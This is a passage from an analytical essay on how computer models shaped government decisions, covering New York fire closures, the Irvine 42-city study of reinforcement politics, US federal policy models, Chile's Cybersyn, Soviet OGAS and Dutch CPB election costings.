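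The city cut fire companies in 1974 and later because of the budget crisis. The model had more effect on which companies the city chose, though Green and Kolesar admit that other considerations, "some overtly political", also mattered. Smithsimon argues that an honest model would have picked the least busy companies, in comfortable parts of Queens and Staten Island. In his account, O'Hagan told RAND to compare companies in poor areas only with each other, so the model never compared them with those quieter companies. Comparing tenements with tenements has a technical justification, because fire spreads faster in them than in detached houses. But the choice of comparison largely determined which neighbourhoods could lose a company, and nobody debated it in public.

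The Wallaces go further and argue that the city wanted to empty these neighbourhoods. Their main evidence is "planned shrinkage", a proposal by the city's housing administrator, Roger Starr, to hasten the decline of poor areas so that the city could eventually concentrate its service cuts there. Starr was promoting this in 1976, after most of the closings, but the Wallaces trace the idea to a book he published ten years earlier. They also found that RAND had sent fire data to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who used it in his 1970 memo advising President Nixon to treat race with "benign neglect". This shows that the data were used to support a political argument, but not that anyone chose which fire companies to close in order to drive people out.

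Wallace and Wallace have stronger evidence about what happened afterwards. According to them, the city reopened only companies it had closed after 1974, mainly in racially integrated areas that were starting to attract wealthier residents. People there could challenge the model because they had political influence and could find experts to expose its faults. Fewer people in poorer areas could do this, and some local politicians there had supported the cuts after officials told them that new alarm boxes with a voice link would make up for the lost companies.

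### The bigger models that nobody used

RAND's square-root rule had far more influence than most urban models of its time, though many of the others were much more ambitious. In the 1960s, San Francisco and Pittsburgh used some of their federal money for renewal planning to commission computer simulations. San Francisco's consultants tried to model the city's housing market so that officials could test how builders and landlords would respond to a policy. Pittsburgh's planners wanted linked models of where people would live and work.

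The political scientist Garry Brewer studied both projects in *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and the Consultant* (1973) and found that neither produced a model that officials could use to make policy. The consultants were interested in research, the officials needed answers to this year's problems, and the politicians liked to be associated with modern methods. None of them had much reason to check whether the models worked. The cities got rid of the models without a public revolt, which is more evidence against the idea that machines take over decisions unless people resist.

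In the same year the planner Douglass Lee published *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*, which listed seven faults in models of this kind. In his view, they

- covered too much of the city at once and served too many purposes
- gave results too coarse for the questions officials asked
- needed enormous amounts of data
- worked differently from how their builders said they did, because of assumptions buried in the equations
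- had so many interacting parts that errors multiplied and nobody could trace them
- picked up further errors from the way computers calculate
- cost too much.

Lee advised planners to start with a particular problem and build the simplest model that would help with it. RAND's fire researchers had reached much the same conclusion. Green and Kolesar say the team's most sophisticated work had limited effect on the department. They say the most influential and longest-lasting model was the simplest one, which estimated the travel time to each alarm box before and after a closure.

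Simple models also spread to other cities. In *Implementation of Emergency Service Deployment Models in Operating Agencies*, Chaiken (1977) followed six emergency service models for eighteen months after their release. One model went to no agencies, and another went to 39. Over half of the agencies that acquired a model used it, and with one exception nearly all the users changed their operations as a result. Chaiken had helped develop RAND's models, so he had an interest in their success, but a count of users is fairly easy to verify.

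Politicians did not always welcome the results. In 1981 the New York mayor's office hired Green and Kolesar to study whether police cars needed two officers or could manage with one. They found that one-officer cars would save staff but put about 40 per cent more cars on the street, which might overload the dispatchers who sent help to officers in danger. They recommended a small trial, but the mayor's office wanted to go ahead at once. When Green and Kolesar refused to support this, the office withheld part of their fee and threatened to sue for the model, hoping another analyst would use it to back the plan.

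New York's fire department was still using a version of the simple model in 2003, when Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six firehouses to help fill a budget gap of almost $4 billion. Residents demonstrated, and City Council members questioned whether the model was valid. The fire commissioner answered with three months of actual response times, which he said matched the model's predictions. Green and Kolesar interviewed the staff who ran the model and found that none of them had been trained in this kind of modelling. The original program could give more weight to places with more alarms, but the department had lost that feature at some point, and nobody understood the old code well enough to restore it.

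## Did computers shift power inside government to technicians?

New York's mayors and fire chief used RAND's models for their own purposes, but one city can't show who usually gains power when a government starts using computers. In the 1960s and 1970s, many writers expected technicians to gain power because nobody else understood computers. In 1976, a research project called URBIS, based at the University of California, Irvine, sent investigators to 42 American cities to find out.

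### Five guesses about who would gain

*Automated Information Systems and Urban Decision Making* (Kraemer, Danziger and Dutton, 1978) reports on a study of 42 cities that had more than 50,000 people and already used computers. Six investigators interviewed officials and read records, putting an average of three weeks' work into each city. They also handed out questionnaires, which about 75 people in each city filled in, a response rate of 82 per cent.

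Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, used this material to compare five hypotheses about who gains influence from computing.

| Hypothesis | Who should gain | What happened in the 42 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | City managers and other top administrators | Managers gained in about 27% of cities |
| Technocratic | Planners who could use statistics and computer models | Planners gained in about 27% |
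| Old-style | Elected mayors and councils | Mayors gained in 19%, councils in 5% |
| Pluralist | All kinds of official together | All kinds gained somewhere, but one official's gain did not make another's more likely |
| Reinforcement | Whoever already ran the city | The winners varied with the city's size and form of government |

The "technicians" in this test were planners, not the staff who ran the machines, so a data-processing manager who decided whose requests came first would probably not have shown up in the results. However, Kraemer and Dutton cite Alan Westin's case studies of federal, state and local agencies, which found no sign that information specialists were displacing top or middle managers.

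Computing had changed at least one official's influence in about 80 per cent of the cities, but usually only slightly. Many cities had data banks on their population, land and economy, but any given kind of official used them regularly in only about a tenth of cities. Managers made more use of records of the city's own operations, such as spending and staffing, and in about half the cities they regularly used these to monitor departments. A quarter of all officials told Kraemer and colleagues that computer data were very useful during the annual budget, but fewer than one in twenty found them very useful for solving the city's problems. This makes it unlikely that planners could use the data to take over policy.

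Kraemer and Dutton define a power shift as one person's gain at another's expense, so cities with winners should also have losers. But somebody gained influence in 54 per cent of the cities and somebody lost it in 27 per cent, and these figures add up to the total of about 80 per cent only if hardly any city had both. Perhaps the investigators found it easier to notice one side of a shift than both.

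### Why reinforcement fitted best

Different officials gained influence from computers in different cities. The pluralist hypothesis, that they were all gaining together, at first looked right because in cities where one kind of official used computers a lot, the others usually did too. But the cities where planners gained influence did not tend to be the ones where the mayor or the manager gained it.

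Kraemer and Dutton then compared cities by who ran them. Computing tended to help the mayor where the charter made the mayor strong, and the manager in cities with a council and an appointed manager. In large cities, where departments had more independence, planners and departments gained power and the top manager tended to lose it. Managers were also less likely to gain power where mayors and councils had a say in decisions about computers.

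*Computers and Politics* (1982), a study of American local governments, concluded that computing mostly strengthens the people who already control an organisation, a pattern it called reinforcement politics. Those people decide which systems to buy and who gets the reports. Suppose a city manager orders an accounting system that prints a weekly list of departments that are overspending. If the list goes only to him, he can question department heads more closely than before, while the council still sees a budget once a year. He doesn't need to understand programming to benefit.

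A computer system won't achieve much if the people in control don't want it. *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (Kraemer and King, 2003) gives an example from the 1970s, when federal officials and many state and local governments tried to use shared computer files to bring scattered social service agencies together, hoping that central budgeting and monitoring would follow. The local agencies saw no benefit to themselves, and the systems disappeared along with the reform.

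Reinforcement is hard to test, because almost anyone who gained power can be said to have had it already. Kraemer and Dutton partly avoided this problem by using facts such as the form of government and the size of the population to identify who was in charge. But they visited each city only once, in 1976, and had to reconstruct what had changed. Buying a computer doesn't change a city's charter, so the findings about mayors and managers are fairly safe. The finding about planners is less safe, because they couldn't tell from a single visit whether planners in a large city were independent before the computers came or became independent partly because of them.

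The measure of influence also depended on judgement. Usually two investigators rated each city, and they went back over their notes when they disagreed. Kraemer and Dutton report in their results that planners gained influence in about 27 per cent of cities, but give the figure as about a third in their discussion, so small differences between officials may not be meaningful.

### What the councils lost

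City councils lost influence in 20 per cent of the cities and gained it in 5 per cent. They were the only officials who generally lost influence more often than they gained it.

This matters more for democratic deliberation than the contest between planners and managers, because the council is where residents' representatives argue in public before a binding vote. "Reinforcement" means that no new class of technicians is seizing power, but it further weakened any council that was already weak. A council in a city-manager government can dismiss its manager whenever it likes, but it needs to know when he is wrong. If he tells members that a new bus route will lose $2 million a year, and only his staff can run the figures, members can reject the forecast but they can't correct it. Weber described this problem, of the amateur among professionals, before government files were computerized.

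Kraemer and Dutton thought the councils lost power largely because earlier municipal reformers had succeeded in giving managers and planners enough influence to turn a new technology to their own advantage. If so, decisions about city charters, many of them made before electronic computers existed, helped determine who benefited from computers in the 1970s.

That is a problem for both forms of the inevitability thesis. If technical progress moved power to technicians by itself, it should have done so in strong-mayor cities too. Of the study's findings, those on councils best fit the weak form, because councils lost influence in some cities without anyone having clearly set out to weaken them. Still, most councils did not lose influence, and Kraemer and Dutton found no council that could no longer change a decision, so the losses fell well short of displacement.

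### The government and everyone else

The 42-city study measured power among officials, so it doesn't show whether the city government as a whole gained power over residents. Kraemer and Dutton recognised this, pointing out that using a computer to send utility bills has no obvious effect on relations between managers and planners but may well affect relations between the government and the public.

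Two other studies by members of the same group address the question more directly. In *Technology and Urban Management*, Dutton and Kraemer (1977) used a 1975 national survey of larger cities and counties. They found support for the idea that when computers supply top managers with information, those managers gain control over their staff, the people their agencies serve, and elected officials without professional training. But the evidence came from the chief executives' own answers, and executives who like computers may overestimate how much computers have helped them.

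Kraemer and Kling (1985), in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, looked instead at what governments had bought. They listed 264 uses of computers that were available to local governments and sorted them by whether they served the public directly or helped run the administration, and by how much control they gave the government over people. A system for dispatching fire engines, for example, serves residents directly and hardly controls them. A system for tracking unpaid traffic tickets also deals directly with residents, but it is meant to make them pay their fines.

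Of all the uses on the list, 19 per cent served the public directly with little control, compared with about 12 per cent of the programs that local governments actually had. By 1975 the most common uses were in finance and policing, while only about a fifth of local governments had similar computer support for libraries and parks. Kraemer and Kling concluded that governments were using computers more for efficiency and control than to give citizens choices.

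This is good evidence of what cities prioritized, but weaker evidence of who held power. Cities have to pay their staff and collect their taxes, and many residents want the police to catch people who ignore their tickets. More programs for libraries and parks would have improved services, but they wouldn't have given anyone a say in how the city spent its money.

### Washington's models

*Models, Facts, and the Policy Process* (King and Kraemer, 1992) describes how researchers at a West German national laboratory asked some of the Irvine group in 1977 to help them understand why German ministries showed little interest in the laboratory's policy models. The models were good, and one predicted how many students would take up national grants. American agencies used similar models all the time, and the Germans suspected that the Americans had found a better way to introduce them.

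The group studied American federal models from 1978 to 1981. Kraemer and King (1986) explain in *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making* that they chose models agencies had already been using for more than five years. The study can therefore show why some models succeeded, but not how often models fail.

A company called Data Resources, Incorporated (DRI) sold a model of the whole American economy. Its equations linked variables such as spending, prices, interest rates and employment, with the strength of each link estimated from past data. An analyst could change a tax rate, run the model, and get a forecast of economic growth and government revenue.

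The other two, TRIM and MATH, started from individual households, applying the rules of a welfare program to the records of each family in a sample. Suppose each household in the sample represents 7,000 across the country, and Congress is considering a lower income limit for food stamps. If 50 households in the sample would no longer qualify, the model estimates that 350,000 households nationwide would lose their stamps. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, developed TRIM, and some of the people who had worked on it then built MATH at another organisation.

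King and Kraemer wrote that Americans used models because models helped them win arguments, and called this "datawars". The German researchers had wrongly guessed that Americans had a special skill at introducing models.

The number of people receiving food stamps rose sharply in 1974 and 1975, and critics in Congress, the White House budget office and the press used figures to attack the program. The agency that ran it had no comparable figures, so it paid for a food stamp section in the MATH model. In 1976 conservatives on the House Agriculture Committee said that MATH had a liberal bias, and the committee built its own simple model to avoid a fight over MATH. Analysts had also noticed that politicians gave more attention to charts showing how many people would gain or lose in each congressional district, and began to produce these charts routinely.

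Agencies also acquired copies of their opponents' models. The most important of these agencies was the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974 so that it would no longer depend on the president's staff for budget analysis. A few years earlier, members of Congress had complained that they couldn't get the documents behind program budgeting. The CBO gave them analysts who could check the administration's calculations. When President Jimmy Carter's administration proposed a welfare reform in 1977, the CBO analyzed it with the same model that the welfare department had used. Kraemer and King call this "accountability modeling". If the CBO's figures still differed from the department's, the department couldn't blame the choice of model.

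Ronald Reagan's officials arrived in 1981 believing that tax cuts would do more for growth than the established models predicted. King and Kraemer report that the CBO and others soon forecast bad results from the new administration's policies, and that the administration had few forecasts of its own to answer with. Jodie Allen, a Labor Department official, summed up the general rule as "some numbers beat no numbers every time". The administration's supporters promoted a new model from Claremont, California, but economists on both sides dismissed it as incomplete and naive. The commercial firms then built more serious models that reflected conservative views.

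King and Kraemer's account comes mainly from interviews. They began with the people who built the models, who suggested users to talk to, and those users suggested others. They also spoke to some outsiders, but the people they found through these referrals probably thought models mattered more than the average official did.

### Fifteen hundred runs of the tax model

The Treasury's income tax model is the best example of politicians using a model for advice. Analysts adjusted its 50,000 tax returns to reflect how incomes and families would change over the next few years, applied a proposed tax law to each one, and added up the results. In 1980 the Treasury ran the model nearly 1,500 times, about six times every working day, mostly because someone in the administration or Congress wanted to change the tax law.

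The model was most useful for showing politicians what not to propose. For example, if it showed that a new tax would cost more to collect than it would raise, the member who had thought of the tax could drop the idea before anyone else did the calculation.

The model didn't make decisions for politicians, even though they consulted it six times a day. King and Kraemer say that it correctly forecast that Reagan's tax legislation would reduce revenue, with serious consequences for the deficit, and Congress passed the legislation anyway because leaders of both parties wanted credit for tax reform. This may have been a bad decision, but it was clearly a political one.

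### Why the Germans left their models on the shelf

In West Germany, technical support for policy came mainly from the central bank and the federal statistics office. Both were highly independent, and people assumed that their expertise was non-political. King and Kraemer argue that neither wanted its models and data used in political fights, because taking the losing side might offend powerful people and make its figures look unreliable. Politicians who wanted evidence to use against their opponents therefore got little from either institution, and the models had hardly any effect on policy.

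This is almost the opposite of what the technocratic hypothesis predicts. The German experts had independence, respect and good models, but because they stayed out of politics, politicians had little reason to use the models.

The comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence. King and Kraemer looked closely at only one German model, the one for student grants, which was not formally part of their study. The two political systems also differ in ways that could explain the result. A German chancellor normally has a majority in parliament, while an American president often faces a Congress run by the other party, which has good reason to pay for its own analysts. A single official model can also be influential, as in the Netherlands, where politicians have relied heavily on the one run by the government's planning bureau.

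### Do rival models improve the argument?

King and Kraemer thought rival models improved public debate, even though people used them as political weapons. Whoever builds a model has to write down what it includes and assumes. Suppose one senator says a tax cut will pay for itself and another says it will ruin the country. If their models differ because one assumes people will work 5 per cent more after the cut and the other assumes no change, the senators can argue about that number, and economists can look for evidence on it. Cheating is also harder when the other side has a copy of the model and can rerun it.

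Some of what happened supports this, since technical work could be challenged. Economists quickly exposed the Claremont model's faults, and the CBO could test the welfare department's figures directly.

But Kraemer and King's study did not measure whether debates or decisions got better. They measured a model's success mainly by how much people used it, and their definition of political use included delaying a decision, confusing an issue and justifying a choice already made. They also found that politicians wanted a single figure and disliked hearing how uncertain it was. A forecast that a program will cost between $3 billion and $6 billion is less useful in a speech than a forecast of $4 billion, even if the range reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

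Rivalry is also a poor way to catch errors that both sides share. If the White House and Congress both rent the same model of the economy, each can check the other's arithmetic, but neither will notice a fault in the equations. The main commercial models failed to predict the huge changes in energy prices in the early 1970s. Critics pointed this out loudly, but agencies kept using the models, and nobody made a concerted effort to find out how accurate each one was. So the case for rival models is strongest when they start from different assumptions and somebody compares their forecasts with what happened.

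### Who could afford a model?

The Congressional Budget Office reportedly spent over $1 million on DRI's services in 1980. The welfare department apparently spent $1 million on computer time alone running its model in 1977. Staff needed about two years to learn to run the MATH model without help, so agencies tried to hire each other's analysts. Kraemer and King acknowledge that not every group could afford to take part in a policy fight.

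A family on food stamps couldn't request a run of the MATH model, though its circumstances might have been recorded in the model's sample. Its member of Congress could request one, which was a real advantage. The charts of winners and losers by district may even have led some members to consider people they would otherwise have overlooked.

The charts were less useful to people whose objections were not about totals. Someone could argue that it was unjust to cut off a family for earning a few dollars too much, but Allen's rule suggests that this argument would lose to an estimate of what the cut would save. King and Kraemer wanted models to help people with different views find common ground, and they probably did so for people who had models. But the spread of models could also discredit people without them, because an argument without figures now looked like guesswork.

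King and Kraemer advised modellers to make sure that every legitimate side in a debate got modelling support, either as a right or with money from charitable foundations. Congress had gained its own analysts by creating the Congressional Budget Office, but food stamp recipients had no money to hire any.

There may be a simpler way to include the public. Kraemer and Dedrick (1997), in *Computing and Public Organizations*, describe a 1988 study by Judith Innes of environmental impact assessments and federal grants for community development. In both cases agencies had to collect data but seldom used it directly in their decisions. The data still helped residents who had previously had little influence draw attention to problems and take part in planning. They needed access to the figures and an agency that had to listen, but not a model.

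### Has the finding lasted?

Kraemer and Dedrick thought Innes's results called the reinforcement finding into question. The people in charge of an organisation might still use computers to strengthen their position within it, but electronic data could also help people outside it. They thought networked personal computers and email might give new people influence inside government too, and that nobody yet understood these effects well. They had trouble finding new research, and noted that some of the articles they reviewed only restated older findings.

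In *The Impacts of Information Technology on Public Administration*, Danziger and Andersen (2002) reviewed more than 1,000 issues of research journals from 1987 to 2000 and collected 230 findings about the effects of information technology on government. Almost half concerned what public bodies were able to do, and more than a quarter concerned how political actors dealt with each other. Relatively few concerned who got what. These counts are compatible with reinforcement but don't test it, because a change in how officials deal with each other doesn't necessarily change who makes the decisions.

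By 2003, when most American governments had websites, Kraemer and King said they believed even more strongly than before that technology does not reform government by itself. They cited the political scientist Jane Fountain, who had expected the internet to overwhelm existing organisations. After studying federal agencies, she concluded that even the most innovative uses left the underlying political relationships intact. In Kraemer and King's view, the main beneficiaries had been the parts of government that the dominant politicians and administrators favoured, rather than technical elites or ordinary citizens.

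They admitted that much of their evidence predated the 1990s. Kraemer had also worked on most of the main studies behind the finding, usually with Dutton or King, so its frequent appearance in the literature is weaker support than it seems. Fountain's work is stronger support because she came from outside the group and had initially expected the opposite.

Agre (2002) reached a similar view about the internet's role in politics, proposing an "amplification model" in which people use new technology to pursue goals and relationships that their institutions have already established. In the 2020s, a similar view was still common among scholars of digital government, who held that technology creates an opportunity for change but organisations have to carry out most of that change themselves.

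If computers amplify existing political arrangements, they should be able to amplify public argument too. Santa Monica, California, set up a public network that let residents message the city government and hold discussions with officials and each other from home, work or public terminals. Kraemer and King count this as reinforcement because the city already had a strong tradition of liberal politics and citizen participation. They support the point with a study of four Swedish municipalities, where attempts to use the internet for democracy strengthened the existing procedures of formal politics. Residents there could communicate more directly with their politicians, but the change strengthened the politicians' position more because they chose what to discuss.

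## Did computers allow economies to be planned without political argument?

The computers described so far helped officials run cities or argue about particular programs. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers in the Soviet Union and Chile wanted to use computers to manage national economies, but neither project got far. Economists in the Netherlands took on a smaller job, calculating what political parties' election promises would cost, and they still do it.

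### Chile's factories report by telex

Chileans elected the socialist Salvador Allende president in 1970. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other companies, in some cases because workers had seized a factory on their own initiative. It divided the management jobs equally among the parties in its coalition, whether or not a party had enough competent people. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, Corfo, wrote to Stafford Beer for help. Beer was a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to running companies.

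The historian Eden Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that Beer believed governments with up-to-date information could let expert knowledge, rather than bureaucratic politics, guide policy. Allende had a different emphasis and, by Beer's account, insisted that the system should reduce bureaucracy, spread control and let workers take part.

*Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) describes how Cybersyn was supposed to work. Engineers would visit each factory, draw a flow chart of its production and choose about five figures to watch, such as raw materials used. They also tracked the share of workers absent, as a sign of unrest. Every day the firm would send its figures to the capital by telex, a machine that transmits typed text over a telephone line. A computer there would compare them with the factory's normal range and recent trend, and discard everything that looked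 normal.

Suppose a textile mill usually weaves between 9,000 and 11,000 metres of cloth a day, and one day it reports 7,000. Only the mill's manager would get a warning, and he would have a fixed time to solve the problem however he liked. If he failed, the warning would go to a committee for the textile industry, and then to Corfo's senior managers. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom", because a longer limit gave a factory more independence. How much independence factories should have was one of the main disputes in Chilean socialism, and under this design engineers would settle it factory by factory.

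Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered that in practice his office processed the figures every afternoon and sent the results straight to Corfo without telling the factory managers.

| Part of Cybersyn | What it was for | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Carrying figures and messages between firms and the capital | The government used it regularly |
| Statistical software | Spotting problems in production early | It produced its first results in March 1972 |
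| Economic simulator | Testing policies before adopting them | It never got past the experimental stage |
| Operations room | Showing senior officials the figures so that they could decide together | The team finished a prototype in December 1972, but nobody governed from it |

By May 1973, over a hundred firms, about 27 per cent of the nationalised total, belonged to the system in some form. Few of their workers knew about it. Beer wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories, but the engineers often talked down to them or dealt only with the managers. One engineer wrote to Beer in 1973 that people accepted the work only as a way of making traditional management more effective. Researchers would soon find much the same reinforcement in American cities. But in at least one firm, the electrical equipment maker Mademsa, employees used the production figures to argue for bonuses.

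### Two hundred trucks

In October 1972 about 40,000 truck owners went on strike against Allende's government, with substantial American funding. Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012) describes how Flores set up command centres for transport, energy, food and other supplies, and linked them by telex to the presidential palace. Officials learned from some 2,000 messages a day which roads were open and where fuel or materials were running short. An energy official recalled using the network with colleagues to direct the 200 trucks still working for the government. When the strike ended on 2 November, Allende was still in office, though he had brought three senior military officers into his cabinet.

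This was Cybersyn's greatest success, but it owed little to the forecasting software, and the operations room wasn't finished. Officials read messages and decided what to do. A sceptical online account, also called *Project Cybersyn*, argues that only the telex network was useful, and notes that the government didn't use it for its intended purpose. We can't tell whether the government would have fallen without the network. People outside the project team agreed that it helped, but the evidence is mostly recollections of people who worked for the government.

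Flores became economy minister and attributed the appointment to his part in the strike. That November, a colleague wrote to Beer that the team's power and influence had grown beyond its wildest fantasies. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) argues that gaining power was the purpose from the start, and that a small faction in the coalition used the unrest in the factories to promote itself and an esoteric project. Medina's evidence partly supports this. Flores hoped to win support as minister through what he called "a certain myth" about his scientific qualifications. But Medina also found engineers who simply wanted to bring some order to the economy. Flores himself drifted away from the project once he saw that it could do little about inflation and shortages.

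The press thought Cybersyn was much more powerful than it was. In January 1973 the Observer, a British newspaper, ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer", and a Chilean magazine warned that the government was controlling people by computer. At the time the system consisted of daily telexes, one shared mainframe and a room that nobody used. The critics had better reason to worry about what such a system might become. Beer himself feared that an old style of government might use his tools for oppression, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

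Cybersyn did not displace democratic deliberation. Chileans disagreed mainly about who should own the factories, and they fought over that in Congress, in the factories and on the roads. The opposition Christian Democrats tried to require Congress's approval for every expropriation. Cybersyn measured production, such as how much cloth a mill made, which had no bearing on who should own the mill.

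The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and stopped work on the project. By 1975 the military government had adopted the plans of economists known as the "Chicago Boys", which included selling most of the nationalised firms and laying off 80,000 government employees. These economists had far more influence over Chile's economy than Beer's team ever did, and that influence came from the dictatorship rather than from computers.

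### A dial in the living room

In March 1972 Beer proposed giving meters to a representative sample of Chilean households. While a politician spoke on television, people would turn a dial to show how pleased or unhappy they were, and the government or the studio would see the result. He thought this would help the government respond to people instead of repressing them. The team built a few prototypes.

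Turning a dial is not deliberation, because it gives no reasons. Suppose a minister announces a higher price for bread and two viewers turn their dials to "unhappy". One can't afford the new price, and the other grows wheat and thinks the increase is too small. The minister learns that they are unhappy but not whether to lower the price or raise it further. The meter would have shown that Dewey's shoe pinched but not where, which the wearer knew. P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk* quotes the writer Evgeny Morozov making a similar point, that the device would measure only raw pleasure or pain. Viewers also couldn't raise a subject the politician had avoided, or change their minds after hearing each other.

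Like a reading from the household meters, a vote doesn't come with reasons, but it binds the government and usually follows weeks of argument. The meters might have prompted useful questions, since an interviewer who saw the needle drop could ask the minister why. But Beer called both the meters and the factory warnings "algedonic", from the Greek for pain and pleasure. In both cases, people at the bottom would send a signal and people at the top would decide what it meant.

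### Glushkov goes to the Kremlin

In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov designed a bigger system, OGAS, a national network for managing the planned economy. It would connect a centre in Moscow to regional centres, and these to terminals in factories and offices. Planners would get figures directly from the enterprises and use them to work out what each one should produce. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash.

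Soviet citizens could not freely debate economic policy, so OGAS had no public deliberation to displace. The case tests only whether a technique can override the interests of officials who would lose from it. Glushkov had unusually good support. He ran a well-funded institute and was good at building alliances. According to the New East Digital Archive, the party leader Leonid Brezhnev and the premier Aleksei Kosygin had promised to back him.

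On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo, the small group that governed the country. Brezhnev and Kosygin were absent. The Politburo "neither fully rejected nor approved" OGAS, as Benjamin Peters puts it in his history of the project, *How Not to Network a Nation* (quoted in a review by Danny Reviews). It did not fund the full network, and in 1971 the party congress endorsed only more local information systems.

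The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, was one of the main opponents. The plan put the network under the Central Statistical Administration, which he saw as a threat to his ministry. In a planned economy, officials bargain with figures. If a ministry's factories can make 120,000 tractors a year but it admits to only 100,000, it gets an easy target. A rival that could see the factories' own records could expose the difference. Local systems let officials use computers without sharing their records, which may be why the party was willing to pay for them.

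Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames the failure on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions and officials. He contrasts this with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which grew out of state subsidies and collaborative research. Hutchings notes in *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* that Peters doesn't think the Soviet failure was inevitable. Soviet scientists and officials tried many times to build a national network between 1959 and 1989 and never succeeded, so one badly attended meeting can't be the whole explanation, though it might well have gone differently if Brezhnev and Kosygin had been there.

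OGAS counts against the strong inevitability thesis, because the Soviet economy was extremely complex and its leaders still left the old ministries in charge. But OGAS is an imperfect counterexample, because nobody showed that the network would have worked. Faster reports from factories could still have been false, and the Politburo would still have had to decide how many flats were worth one tank. A defender of the thesis could add that the Soviet economy eventually failed. OGAS is easily reconciled with the weak thesis, because Garbuzov did resist, although he did so to protect his ministry rather than the public.

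### How the Dutch cost a manifesto

The Centraal Planbureau (CPB), or Central Planning Bureau, doesn't plan anything, despite its name. It is the Dutch government's economic research institute, and since 1986 it has calculated the effects of parties' programs before general elections. Parties choose whether to take part. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* ("Charted Choices"), its analysis for the 2023 election, gives the aim as making the parties' choices concrete and comparable. The process works like this:

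1. CPB publishes a baseline, which is its forecast for the budget and the economy if the next government changes nothing.
2. Each party submits a list of measures. CPB works from this list and not from the manifesto that the party gives voters.
3. CPB's staff question the party until each measure is specific enough to calculate.
4. They estimate how much the measures would change spending and taxes compared with the baseline, and then model the effects on the economy, household incomes and poverty.
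5. CPB publishes the results for all the parties together, along with the measures each one submitted.

A party that promises "affordable childcare", for instance, has to say which parents would pay less, how much less, and from what year. CPB calculated that the conservative-liberal VVD's list for 2023 would cut government spending by a net €9.7 billion in 2028, before allowing for any reaction by the economy.

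CPB (2023) included only promised measures worth more than €200 million, twice the limit it had used in 2021. A €150 million plan for legal aid would have been included in 2021 but not in 2023, though it could matter a great deal to people who need a lawyer.

CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025) lists ten parties that took part before the election of 29 October 2025: GroenLinks-PvdA, VVD, NSC, D66, BBB, CDA, SGP, ChristenUnie, Volt and JA21. Eight parties had taken part in 2023. NSC and BBB joined for the first time in 2025. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom (PVV), which won the most seats in 2023, stayed out both times.

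### Do parties write for the model?

If a tax cut creates jobs in a model, a party that wants a good employment figure has a reason to submit that cut, whatever it intends to do in office. The best recent sign of this behaviour comes from Laka's *Inventarisatie van standpunten over kernenergie in de programma's van politieke partijen* (2025). It found that CDA, D66, Volt and ChristenUnie supported nuclear power in their manifestos but took billions away from it in the packages they submitted to CPB for costing.

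Laka campaigns against nuclear power, and the differences may have innocent explanations, such as a party expecting private investors to pay or the main costs to fall after 2030. The comparison shows that what a party tells voters and what it tells CPB can differ substantially. It doesn't show that the model caused the difference, since a party could have cut the nuclear money to pay for something else. But Laka could make the comparison only because CPB publishes what the parties submit, so the costing also helped an outside group expose the discrepancies.

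CPB's assumptions can also favour some parties over others. The Wynia's Week opinion piece *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB* criticises CPB for giving every party the same long-run growth trend, so that a party whose policies would speed up growth gets no credit for it. This is a real limitation, but fixing it would require CPB to judge whether lower taxes or better schools do more for growth over several decades, and the parties disagree about that partly for political reasons. Whichever method CPB chooses, every party gets its figures from the same institution, so there is no rival model to expose CPB's mistakes, as there was in Washington.

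The case for costing is that it lets voters compare the parties on the same terms. Before the 2025 election Frans Timmermans, the leader of GroenLinks-PvdA, said on television that the VVD's program would push over 150,000 people into poverty by 2030, while his own would lift 170,000 out of it. Both figures came from CPB, so the VVD could not dismiss them as his inventions, though it could still argue that the policy was worth it or that CPB measured poverty badly. Jaspers (2025), a critic, tells this story in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* and calls the report of over 300 pages a maze. Most voters will see only the figures that politicians and journalists pick out, and politicians will pick those that suit them.

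*Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), CPB's evaluation of its own work, found that parties, ministries and the media broadly valued the costing, though some thought the long-term indicators were of limited use. These are professionals who use the figures, so their satisfaction doesn't show whether the figures help voters choose better.

Like the American welfare models, costing could discredit arguments without figures. But the PVV's victory in 2023 suggests that a party can succeed without CPB's approval. Members of parliament can also question costings. In 2026, they asked whether one had left out a planned saving on the civil service, and what would happen if wages grew more slowly and the government didn't cut social security (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

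### Why the costing lasted

The engineers in Chile and the Soviet Union needed information from people who had little to gain by supplying it. Cybersyn's team repeatedly had to remind factory managers to send their daily figures, and Soviet officials had good reasons to guard theirs. Dutch parties hand over their plans because they want figures that make them look responsible, and a party that expects to look bad can stay away.

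The two larger projects also depended on the support of a few people. Mademsa dropped Cybersyn when the manager who supported it left, and Glushkov's most powerful supporters missed the meeting that decided his project's future. CPB works for parties in government and in opposition, so it still has users for its figures when the government changes.

Chile is the weaker comparison because the coup would have ended Cybersyn however well the system worked. With another ten years, Chilean managers might have come to rely on it. OGAS is better evidence because its opponents stopped it over what it would have done to them.

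CPB asked much less of the people in power, because costing a party's program takes no decision away from anyone. After an election, the parties can drop any of the measures while they negotiate a coalition. A party that dislikes CPB's figures can also ignore them and see what the voters think, whereas an independent central bank can raise interest rates against a government's wishes.

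## What happens when elected governments hand decisions to independent experts?

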